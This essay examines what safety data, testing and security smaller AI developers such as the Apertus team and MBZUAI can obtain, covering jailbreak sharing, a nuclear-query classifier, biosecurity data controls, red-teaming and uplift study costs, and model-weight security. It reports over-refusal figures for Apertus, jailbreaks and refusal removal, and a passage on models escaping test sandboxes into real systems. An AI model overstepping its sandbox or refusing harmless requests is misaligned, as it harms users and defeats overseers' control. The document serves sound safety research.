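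Smaller developers can be more open than large labs about how they collect and clean data. Anyone can rerun the Apertus data pipeline, look up which crawlers the team counted as AI crawlers, and see that Russian had no toxicity filter. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the leading developers they reviewed had published precise details of what it filtered out, how, or how much. Casper and colleagues found in 2026 that such details were still often missing. A large lab's filters may well be better than those used for Apertus, but outsiders cannot check.

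Open developers can still publish documentation that is hard to follow, though. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, graded the summary of training data that EU law required the Swiss team to publish for Apertus 1.5. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gives the summary a C for transparency and a C+ for usefulness. The summary earned full marks for its account of public collections and data processing, but almost none for its account of crawled text, because it confirms that crawlers were used but gives no details. The grades apply only to the summary, and the team has published far more elsewhere. But a website owner who wants to know whether Apertus 1.5 was trained on her pages is more likely to open a short summary than a long technical paper.

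A public developer may also be able to collect data that a large lab would not bother with. The Swiss team used dictionaries and translated texts to build nearly 47,000 training examples in Romansh, a Swiss national language with about 60,000 speakers. The larger Apertus model then translated between German and all six written forms of Romansh better than Meta's Llama 3.3, a model of the same size. The scores for some forms are still low, and Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, but a few people with the right dictionaries outperformed a much richer company on this task. The same approach could supply the labelled examples of abuse that the toxicity filter lacks in most of its languages, if the team can find speakers willing to read and label them.

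## Which safety data can smaller developers not obtain?

A smaller developer with enough money could hire Russian speakers to label abusive text, but other safety data is harder to buy. Large labs hold records of how people misuse their chatbots, and they tell one another about new attacks. Governments keep much of what they know about weapons secret.

### Conversations with real users

A company with a popular chatbot can learn from attacks that its own staff would not have invented. Typically, classifiers scan conversations and flag suspicious ones for review by people or another AI model. If an attack is real, the company can block the account and add the text to the training data for its next filter. False alarms are also useful as examples of what the filter should let through.

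Scale matters because the most dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains one. A service with 100 million conversations a day would receive about 1,000 of these requests daily, while a collection of a million conversations would contain about ten.

Two well-known public collections have about a million chatbot conversations each. People contributed to the first, WildChat, by agreeing to share what they typed in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. The version used in *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) has 1,039,785 conversations, mostly with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and ends in May 2024. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) introduced the second, which comes from a public website for trying out chatbots. It covers 25 models and up to 210,000 IP addresses but records less about the users, according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026).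 Few people in those years used AI agents that work alone for hours, so the logs probably contain little information about how such agents are misused.

*Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of what people reveal about themselves to chatbots, warns that WildChat's free access may have attracted people with sensitive or forbidden requests. This makes the logs a poor guide to how common misuse is, but more useful to a developer looking for attacks. *WildChat* (2024) reports a wider variety of potentially toxic uses in its logs than in the other collections it examined.

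Privacy concerns make it hard for large labs to share their records of users' conversations. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and their colleagues, and software that deletes email addresses will miss most of this information. Under European data protection law, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to pass these conversations to another developer.

Still, privacy can explain only part of large labs' reluctance to share jailbreaks. The wording of a jailbreak often contains no personal data, and some large labs already give each other collections of jailbreaks, according to the *Progress Update* of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit with six large technology companies as members. If they can share jailbreaks among themselves, they could share at least some with a university. Commercial interest and fear of leaks probably account for much of their reluctance.

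Smaller developers could collect conversations with users' consent, as WildChat did. Public AI and Current AI already offer Apertus to the public, and they could ask users to let the Swiss team read their conversations. The main costs would be computing and staff to remove personal details. The team would soon learn about everyday faults, such as invented facts in Romansh, but it might take years to collect a good sample of serious attacks.

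A developer can also invent conversations. That is how Anthropic tested a filter for questions about nuclear weapons.

### A filter for nuclear questions

A private company cannot easily check whether its chatbot reveals nuclear secrets, because it does not know what the secrets are. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, whose specialists tried to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

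After a year of such tests, NNSA drew up a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it, and they turned it into a classifier. NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so the two tested the classifier on invented prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*).

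The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful, which leaves perhaps 80 to 100 harmless ones. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless nuclear conversations would have about a 40% chance of producing no false alarms on such a test. On a real service, where almost everyone who mentions nuclear weapons has an innocent reason, a 1% rate could produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

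The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's real traffic. Events in the Middle East had prompted people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, recognised them as harmless. Anthropic reports that the classifier otherwise worked well and caught test prompts from company red-teamers who did not know it was running, but it gives no detection rate for real conversations. A developer with only invented prompts could have built much the same classifier, but would not have known that news events caused false alarms until users complained.

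In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, as a blueprint that any AI developer could follow in partnership with NNSA. Few public results have followed. The Forum's *Publications* page lists one item specifically about nuclear risks, a January 2026 research update titled *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*. The update covers the theft of nuclear material and sabotage of civilian facilities. It excludes weapons development because progress there would require classified information, and it leaves designing tests that don't need such information to future work. Members may have received more in private, since the Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* releases material only after expert review. There seems to be no public sign that any developer outside the Forum uses the classifier.

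This data is secret, and a grant would not change that. Switzerland and South Korea have no nuclear weapons, so they have no agency with NNSA's knowledge, and NNSA has no obvious reason to help a foreign university. The loss is probably small, because the experts the Forum consulted said that a would-be attacker's main difficulty is getting nuclear material, not knowledge.

A finished classifier is a good substitute for the list in principle, because a developer can use it without seeing the list. However, anyone who can download the classifier can keep rewording a question until it passes. NNSA or a large lab could instead run the classifier as a service that returns only a verdict and limits the number of queries. But a developer such as the canton of Ticino would probably not want to send questions about its confidential documents to an outside service.

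### Controlled access to biological data

Biology lacks the physical barriers that protect nuclear material, so knowledge matters more there. Specialists have proposed giving different people different levels of access to it. For example, *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a set of biology questions for checking what models refuse, recommends that developers remove the most dangerous material from the training data and that models refuse questions about it from everyone except researchers checking the removal. Verified scientists could get answers in a less dangerous category, under their institutions' supervision. But nobody has systematically set up the identity checks this would need.

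A more detailed proposal, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL) according to what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of special concern; this covers the vast majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
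| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect humans transmissible, harmful or resistant to immunity and medicines |
| BDL-4 | Which variants of potential pandemic viruses are worse than the known natural ones |

BDL-0 data would stay open to everyone, and the controls would become stricter at each higher level. The controls would apply to newly created data, and governments would lift them for a virus that is causing a serious outbreak.

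The case for controlling data at its source rests on experiments with specialised biological models. Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, did poorly on tasks about viruses that infect humans because its developers had left the relevant genomes out of its training data. When researchers later trained it on some of those genomes, it improved at predicting others it had not seen, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports similar results for protein models and concludes that filtering removes the targeted ability selectively but may not withstand further training. Leaving data out of an open-weight model therefore protects little if an attacker can download the same data and train the model on it.

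Smaller developers that publish weights could benefit from such restrictions, even though they would lose access to some data. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that releasing a model openly is less worrying if the data needed to retrain it for harmful uses is controlled.

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge a scientific weakness in the scheme, which is based on the assumption that the most dangerous abilities require laboratory measurements of what viruses do, not only their genetic sequences. Several models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive. If larger models can also predict the most dangerous properties this way, the levels would need revision, and no new rule could restrict the sequences already online.

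For sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments, which health researchers already use for patient records. A researcher sends code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that pass a risk check can leave it. A university could presumably test its model there and get the score. It could not train a model on the most hazardous data and publish the weights, because the weights would have to stay inside. Large training runs might also need special computing clusters or help from a big cloud company, so cost would again be an obstacle.

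Who gets approved would matter as much as the technology. A related paper in *Science* says governments should ensure that biosecurity rules do not exclude researchers from less wealthy institutions or countries, according to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026). That will take effort because identity checks tend to favour people with well-known employers. National interests could also limit access. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposes managed access to American biological data partly to keep the US competitive, which gives little reason to admit foreign developers.

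### What the large labs tell one another

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum still had these six members in June 2026, when its executive director testified before a US House committee (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*). In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious risks.

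According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement lets members share information about weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data, about people who try to steal or manipulate a model, and about dangerous model abilities, such as help with biological weapons. Recipients may use it only for safety and security, for example to train a filter, plan a red-teaming exercise or generate training data that closes a known gap. This information is much of what a smaller developer lacks. The Forum reports that the exchange led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gives no figures or examples to show how large they were.

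The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists the conditions for joining. A company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must also publish how it evaluates and reduces risks, have a review process that can delay or stop a release, support outside safety research, and help pay for the Forum's safety work for at least three years. A large grant would cover this funding, and a conscientious university could probably meet the safety conditions. The Apertus team would still fail the first condition because it does not try to build a frontier model.

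Outsiders get general guidance from the Forum, which has published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. A brief from July 2026 covers testing models for dangerous abilities in several languages, which should interest the Apertus team. The Forum has also released a method for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, which is open for comment until 21 December 2026 (Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*). The method scores how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works, and how easy it is to find and use. A small team could use it to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but would have to find the jailbreaks itself.

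In February 2026 the Forum announced that it would try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. In May it still described this as work in progress. It also plans to distribute tools that are too sensitive to publish. These could help smaller developers more than another brief would, if smaller developers receive them.

The Forum gives reasonable grounds for sharing information within a small group. Companies will not admit weaknesses if they fear that a regulator or competitor will use this against them, and a narrow scope lets the engineers working on a problem talk directly to one another. The law is also unclear. Meserole asked for guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export control rules, and export controls could be a particular problem for developers outside the United States.

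Commercial interest plays a part too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also use the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that train their models on American models' answers without permission, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. US officials estimate that this copying costs American labs billions of dollars a year in profit. Meserole points out that it is also a safety concern, because a copied model can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. But a company like Z.ai is unlikely to be invited into a group that works partly to stop Chinese competitors from copying American models.

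In July 2026 the White House set up Gold Eagle, a channel through which AI companies and operators of banks and utilities share software vulnerabilities that AI has found. *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* (Reuters) reports that developers of open-source AI models take part, but the White House declined to name the participating companies (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Gold Eagle covers flaws in ordinary software, so it would help a developer protect its servers more than its model. Smaller developers had less access to the US government's secret rules for reviewing new models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview that big companies received.

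For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible improvements in AI security. They ranked trusted systems for sharing information about threats and incidents second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. An open collection of security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness. Any smaller developer could use such a collection without joining a sharing system, but it could not safely include attacks that still work.

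### Would wider sharing help attackers?

Sharing a jailbreak with more organizations makes a leak more likely. Universities have a frequent turnover of students and visitors, and few have the security staff of a large lab. The Forum's caution is therefore reasonable, but how far it should go depends on the kind of information. The case for secrecy is much stronger for the highest levels of biological data than for jailbreaks, because a developer can fix its model or filter once it knows about a jailbreak, but nobody can fix the world's vulnerability to a more transmissible virus.

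Publishing jailbreaks once the large labs have fixed them, much as security researchers do with software flaws, could leave smaller developers worse off. A jailbreak that no longer works on Claude may still work on Apertus, and publication would make it available to everyone who wants to misuse a public chatbot in Zurich or Seoul. Smaller developers need to receive the attack privately, and early enough to act on it. If an open-weight model is already in circulation, the people who run public services built on it need the warning most, since they can update a filter.

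A national safety institute could hold the large labs' jailbreaks, run them against a domestic model before release and show the developer only the ones that worked. The large labs would then have to trust one more organisation in each country instead of every university and start-up. Some labs already let the British institute test their unreleased models.

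## Can smaller developers find the dangerous faults in their own models?

A developer that cannot get the large labs' attack records can still search its own model for faults. How many it finds depends on which kinds of test it can afford and staff, and some kinds cost enormously more than others.

### Four kinds of test

| Kind of test | What the developer learns | Indication of cost | What is hardest to get |
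|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | How often the model fails on a fixed list of prompts | The lists are usually free; running and judging them takes some computing | A reliable judge |
| Automated attack | How easily a program gets past the safeguards | $58 to more than $14,000 per model in FAR.AI's estimates | Up-to-date attack methods |
| Expert red-teaming | Whether an answer would really help an attacker | Three weeks of one specialist's time for part of one company's systems | Specialists |
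| Human uplift study | Whether people do more harm with the model than without it | Probably hundreds of participants | Participants, time and safe tasks |

Even a public benchmark can uncover a serious fault. Xu and colleagues gave Apertus 1.5 requests that sound harmful, though many are harmless. The smaller model refused 3.6% of them after the first stage of post-training and 81.5% after the last. For the larger model, the rate rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Some of the requests deserve a refusal, so the exact rates mean little, but the increase is very large. Yet the smaller model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of jailbreaks written by people. It seems to have learned to react to alarming words more than to harmful purposes.

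Benchmarks lose value when developers train towards them. The Swiss team used only three of its safety benchmarks to guide post-training, one each on social bias, toxic language and hazardous knowledge. It held back the others as a check, a precaution that requires almost no extra resources.

Judging the answers can also require fairly modest computing resources. For a test of invented facts, Xu and colleagues replaced the benchmark's original, very large judge model with one of 27 billion weights that they could run themselves. When they repeated the judging with a different model, the rates of invented answers changed by at most two percentage points. The larger Apertus model had become slightly worse, inventing answers to 59.6% of short factual questions, compared with 54.0% for the previous version. Elaborate judging methods may also be unnecessary. RAND, a US research organisation, compared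 five ways of having a model grade open-ended answers, and a single plain scoring guide did best, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026).

In an automated attack, a program tries many versions of a harmful request until one works. FAR.AI's prices are for an attacker who already has its toolkit, and a small team would first have to build or borrow one. The team also has to let the program try often enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

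1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a single attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who tries 15 times has about a 54% chance of succeeding at least once. This is only a rough guide because real attempts are not independent, but a developer that sends each prompt once will measure a much lower success rate than a persistent attacker would achieve. Whitehead reports that Gray Swan's figures for planted instructions count any success within 15 attacks.

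Prices for expert red-teaming are rarely public, but METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has provided one of the few published figures for staff time. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the internal systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. This tested the protection around a model, so it is only loosely comparable to a search for faults in the model. Almost any university could afford three weeks of salary, but finding someone who could do this work is much harder.

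The most demanding kind of test is a human uplift study, which works like a medical trial. Researchers randomly assign some people to use the model and others to work without it, then compare how well the two groups do on a task. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who run such studies and found difficulties from start to finish. Some of the remedies they describe, such as shared libraries of tasks, would save each new team from starting from scratch.

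A simple calculation shows why these studies are expensive. Suppose 10% of people can complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task on their own, and the model raises this to 20%. The number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196

That makes nearly 400 participants. If each worked for 16 hours at $30 an hour, their pay alone would come to almost $190,000.

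A national programme could afford such a study, but it would be poor value for most smaller developers. If a model is well behind the best open-weight models, an attacker would probably gain little by using it instead of them. Large labs have less reason to skip one, but none of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index had run such a study on its current flagship model.

### The Swiss team's tests by hand

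Besides running benchmarks, the Apertus safety staff tested every candidate model by hand before the release of version 1.5. A single risk that was both likely and severe could have stopped the release. The staff posed as users with innocent interests and returned to the same subject over several conversations. They also tested copies of the models with the refusals removed, to see what the models could do for someone who had altered the weights.

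Xu and colleagues also gave outside specialists early access. The Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's centre for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, examined the models' knowledge of weapons. The defence department's Cyber-Defence Campus assessed overall risk, and a private security company, Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, tested for hacking risks. This let a university project with a small safety team draw on specialists whom few large companies employ. Being Swiss and public helped the project, and a start-up might not have got the same response from a government laboratory.

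The models passed mainly because they were not very capable. Without their refusals, they produced weapon recipes that looked realistic, but none the testers examined was complete enough to follow at home or added to what is already on the web. Orange Cyberdefense found the models of limited use for hacking and clearly behind other common open-weight models. They also formatted their answers too unreliably to automate an attack. These are good reasons to release this version, but the team will have to repeat the tests for each stronger one.

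It is hard to know how far to trust the results because Xu and colleagues describe them in words, without reporting the number of prompts or failures. If none of n independent prompts produces a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Thirty prompts without a failure would be consistent with a rate as high as about 10%, and 300 with a rate as high as about 1%. The team sensibly keeps its exact test criteria private because they could help an attacker, but publishing the number of prompts would help readers judge the results without helping an attacker. The team offers its review report on request.

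Some of the manual tests were also easier to pass than others. The testers judged whether the models could support a propaganda campaign by checking whether free online detectors recognised their text as machine-written. The detectors did, but most people who read a social media post never run it through a detector.

The team's test for help with sexual abuse was more inventive, using cases that researchers had drawn from published decisions of the Swiss Supreme Court, so the conduct was certainly illegal. Apertus 1.5 refused much more reliably than the first version, and about as reliably as other open-weight models of its size. Court records are public in many countries, so other national developers could build similar tests without paying for secret data.

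The team also lists what it did not test. It ran out of time, perhaps because it had too few staff, to add a benchmark it had evidently planned on people's emotional attachment to chatbots. It did not specifically check financial, legal or electoral advice. It tried some tests on suicide and self-harm but left out the results because it was not sure they measured the right thing. For a public chatbot in Switzerland, these gaps probably matter more than anything the weapons specialists might have missed.

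### A critical rating and a release

MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, tested K2 Think V2 on a standard set of safety benchmarks and also red-teamed it on regional and cultural subjects. It published the results in January 2026, the day it released the model.

| Area | Subjects | Safe answers | MBZUAI's risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content and public safety | Violence, hate, crime, medicine | 98.20% | Low |
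| Truthfulness and reliability | Misinformation, deception | 97.98% | Low |
| Societal alignment | Discrimination, bias, toxicity | 97.25% | Low |
| Data and infrastructure | Privacy, personal data, physical safety | 83.00% | Critical |

About one answer in six was unsafe in the last area, compared with one in 55 in the first. MBZUAI deserves credit for publishing a bad result alongside its good ones, but it called the performance in this area satisfactory, with room for improvement, which is hard to reconcile with a rating of critical. The future plans in the same announcement cover reasoning, tools and agents but do not mention privacy. In April the university released the model to the public through free phone apps that keep each user's chat history, according to Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI officially launches K2 Think V2 with mobile apps*. The university may have fixed the problem by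 then. If it had not, the apps brought the weakness to people who would type in personal details.

The model also refused 89.5% of requests to write code that exploits a security flaw, which MBZUAI describes as an improvement of over 66%. The earlier model therefore refused about 54% of such requests if the improvement is relative, or about 23% if it is in percentage points. Either way the progress is large, but roughly one request in ten still succeeds, as far as the announcement shows without any special effort by the attacker.

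Somebody bypassed the safeguards of the first K2 Think within hours of its release in September 2025, according to *UAE's new K2 Think AI model jailbroken hours after release* (Çıtak, 2025). The university says its tests of the second version, V2, also covered adversarial manipulation, but its headline figures are sorted by subject and include no separate rate for attacks, so they are weak evidence on whether V2 would resist attacks for longer.

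MBZUAI had enough staff to find the privacy problem and the exploit requests that got through. It lacked either the means to fix them before the release date or a rule that would have delayed the release. The Swiss team had such a rule, but its tests never triggered it.

### Testing the model an attacker would make

The developer of an open-weight model also needs to find out what the model can do after someone has altered it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards, and that the few highly motivated users are the concern.

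Casper and colleagues estimate that an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to alter even a model that withstands thousands of steps of further training. A developer could run the same attack on its own model for about the same price, but it can't try every version, because the result depends on the training data, the number of steps and several other settings. Like harmful training, compressing a model so that it runs on cheaper machines can weaken its safeguards, and a city office or a newsroom might well do that with no bad intentions.

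Few developers run these tests, or at least few publish the results. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer deliberately trained it to be harmful and reported the results before release. OpenAI tested whether an attacker could train the larger gpt-oss model to reach the level that OpenAI calls "High" in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) describes how OpenAI asked outsiders to examine the method. The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below that level, and OpenAI released the weights. METR reviewed only the method and did not judge whether the release was a good idea.

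*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a RAND publication by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), argues that developers largely test open-weight models with methods designed for closed ones, and so miss risks that come from publishing the weights. The researchers propose four approaches, which they call proportional evaluation, and checked 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against them. One family met all four, and most met none.

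Stephen Casper worked on both the RAND review and the earlier paper, so the two are not fully independent. Developers may also have run tests they did not disclose. Even so, one family out of 37 is very low. If a basic test of this kind costs tens of dollars in computing, a lack of know-how, suitable harmful training data or interest explains the low number better than a lack of money does. Large companies that publish weights also seem to skip the tests.

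Apertus 1.5 came out after the period that RAND reviewed. The Swiss team went beyond ordinary practice by using copies of the model with refusals removed, but this covers only part of the threat. It shows what the model already knows, not what it could learn if an attacker trained it on new material, which OpenAI tried to find out for gpt-oss. The Apertus team has the engineers and the computer to run that test, and its contacts at the Spiez Laboratory could probably help choose safe stand-ins for the dangerous material.

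### Why outside testers go to the large labs

The best-known independent testers spend much of their time on a few companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models.

Outside assessors have since gained closer access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees would get roughly the same access as its own staff. Anthropic cannot block their reports, though it can insist on limited redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential details and ask for delays.

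METR, like the UK institute, naturally prioritises the most capable models, and funders reinforce this focus. RAND's *Canary*, a joint project with METR, has a large philanthropic grant to develop tests for frontier systems before their release. Its organisers plan to share their results widely, so smaller developers may benefit from the methods even if no outside group tests their models.

Government programmes are not closing this gap. The US government's voluntary review of new models apparently excludes open-weight ones, including those from American start-ups (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). CAISI has examined some Chinese models, including DeepSeek's. But its interests are partly political, and its parent agency, NIST, published results on how often models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points (NIST, 2025). Few people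 would expect CAISI to examine a Swiss translation model.

Outside assessors can test open-weight models without the developer's permission, and Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that this openness makes the models easier to evaluate. Downloading a model doesn't give an assessor access to the internal plans and monitoring systems that a METR employee at Anthropic sees. A university could readily offer inside access by giving an assessor a desk and a staff account, but it lacks an assessor who would rather work there than at Anthropic.

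Outsiders test smaller developers' models when customers want a comparison. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, found that K2 Think V2 gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer on 52% of questions, compared with 89% for the model it was built on. MBZUAI used the result in its announcement. This kind of testing is useful to a bank or a ministry choosing a model, but it won't show whether the model helps with weapons or whether its safeguards can be bypassed.

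### Tests that get out of hand

Testing can cause harm if the tester lacks a secure place to do it. To find out whether an AI agent can hack, testers give it hacking tools and a target, and they must isolate it from all other systems. Brookings recounts that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped their enclosed test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the platform from which most people download open-weight models. Anthropic disclosed four incidents that summer in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet.

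If companies with large security teams make such mistakes, a university probably will too. Its own model may be too weak to do much damage, but smaller developers also build agents on strong open-weight models from other companies. Testing such an agent on a shared supercomputer would put a capable hacking tool on the same system as other researchers' data. Agent tests therefore need an isolated network, a way to stop the test at once and someone to watch it. A small team may do better to send its agent to an organisation that already has these.

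### Languages the large labs know less well

A national developer has access to many native speakers. They can tell whether a refusal makes sense and whether a translated attack sounds natural, and they can catch insults that a foreigner would miss.

The safety institutes and partner bodies of several countries, led by Singapore's, tried to use this knowledge in a joint test in 2025. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, and had both an AI model and people judge the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of the AI judge also varied, so a developer cannot simply translate an English benchmark and trust the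 scores. The test included no closed models, so it does not show how well the large labs' flagship models behave in Swahili or Telugu.

Singapore had already tried a different method, a contest held in late 2024 by its media and technology authority and the non-profit Humane Intelligence. The participants came from nine Asian countries, with 54 specialists attending in person and more than 300 people joining online. They tried to get four models, including Anthropic's Claude and the South-East Asian model SEA-LION, to repeat cultural stereotypes in English and regional languages. A contest cannot measure how common such answers are, because participants submit the attempts that succeed. But it is a good way to collect examples, since a tester in San Francisco may not recognise a stereotype about a neighbouring region or a minority.

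The Swiss team behind Apertus tested its models manually in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. It chose Serbian, in Cyrillic script, because many people in Switzerland use the language and it has less training text. The safeguards were noticeably weaker in Serbian. Xu and colleagues found that the models refused fewer weapons requests in that language. The models also did not reliably warn users that a piece of health advice was harmful, or reject a false claim that a private person had been involved in a lawsuit. In the other four languages, they consistently gave the warning and almost always rejected the claim.

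A team that tested only in English would have missed all of this. The Swiss team still released the models with these weaknesses, partly because other common open-weight models did worse. That is a fair reason to publish the weights, since withholding Apertus would not have made anyone safer if people used a worse model instead. It is a much weaker reason for a hospital or a city office to offer a chatbot to Serbian speakers, because such an operator could restrict the chatbot to the better-tested languages or add a filter that works in Serbian.

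Automatic tests also gave some cause for concern. On a benchmark that prompts models in several languages and measures how toxic their continuations are, the smaller Apertus model's toxicity rate rose from 4.7% in the first version to 7.9% in version 1.5, and the larger model's from 3.7% to 7.0%. On a separate English benchmark, both versions stayed at 0.5% or below. The two benchmarks use different prompts, so language alone may not explain the gap between them. The increase between versions is easier to interpret, and suggests the new training made the models somewhat worse on this measure outside English.

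Serbian was the only language of its kind in the manual tests, and it has millions of speakers. Most of the languages in Apertus's training text have far fewer, and there is little reason to expect the model's safeguards to work better in those. Romansh was not among the five test languages, although the team had made special training data for it. The 2025 joint test used about 600 prompts per language. A few Romansh speakers could probably translate that many in several weeks. They would then need to read the model's answers themselves, because no automatic judge is likely to be accurate enough in Romansh.

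## Can smaller developers protect their models and systems from attackers?

Testing a model carefully achieves little if an attacker can alter it afterwards, copy it before its safeguards are ready, or read what its users typed. Preventing these attacks is mostly ordinary information security, a much older profession than AI safety, so smaller developers can buy or borrow from others more of what they need than in most other safety work.

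### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes what it would take to stop someone from stealing a leading model. It draws on interviews with 32 specialists from AI companies, government and the security industry, and lists 38 methods of attack. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these against real organisations.

Many of the attack methods are ordinary. An attacker can exploit software that nobody has updated, trick an employee into giving up a password, or find a forgotten copy of the weights on a badly protected machine. The breach at LastPass, a password manager company, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. Attackers can also bribe an employee or plant a job candidate. Some methods are specific to AI, such as asking a model enough questions to train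 an imitation on its answers. The list also includes armed break-ins and military takeovers.

RAND stresses that a strong defence against one kind of attack does not make up for a weak defence against another. A guarded server room does not protect model weights that a researcher keeps on a laptop. This is hard for a small team, which has to do many routine security tasks reasonably well and can't concentrate on one.

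RAND also sorts attackers into five classes by what they can spend on a single operation, and defines a security level for each class. Every level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should mostly stop | What they can spend | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Two-step login, regular updates, access logs |
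| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews, qualified staff always available |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million | Several people's approval for sensitive access, a programme against insider threats, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
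| SL5 | The strongest states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Weight storage cut off from all outside networks, eight independent layers |

SL1 and SL2 consist mainly of practices that any careful company should follow, whether or not it works on AI. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 starts to change how researchers work by letting them use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts ordinary hardware at the most critical points. It judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

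The levels are expert judgements, and nobody seems to have tested whether organisations that meet them suffer fewer thefts. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, the levels smaller developers will mostly use. They disagreed deeply about the top of the scale, where some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone and others thought nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states.

### What it costs

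There seems to be no published estimate of the money or staff a developer would need to reach any of the levels. The sums in the table are attackers' budgets. Gekker and colleagues estimate that a large lab could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years, while SL5 would take at least five years and require help from national security agencies. A university would presumably need longer, if it could reach these levels at all.

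SL2 requires qualified people to be available at all times. A week has 168 hours and one person works about 40 of them, so keeping somebody on shift takes at least five people, before allowing for holidays and illness. Having staff on call at home takes fewer people, and a monitoring company can spread one team across many customers. A developer with 20 employees would almost certainly have to choose one of these cheaper arrangements.

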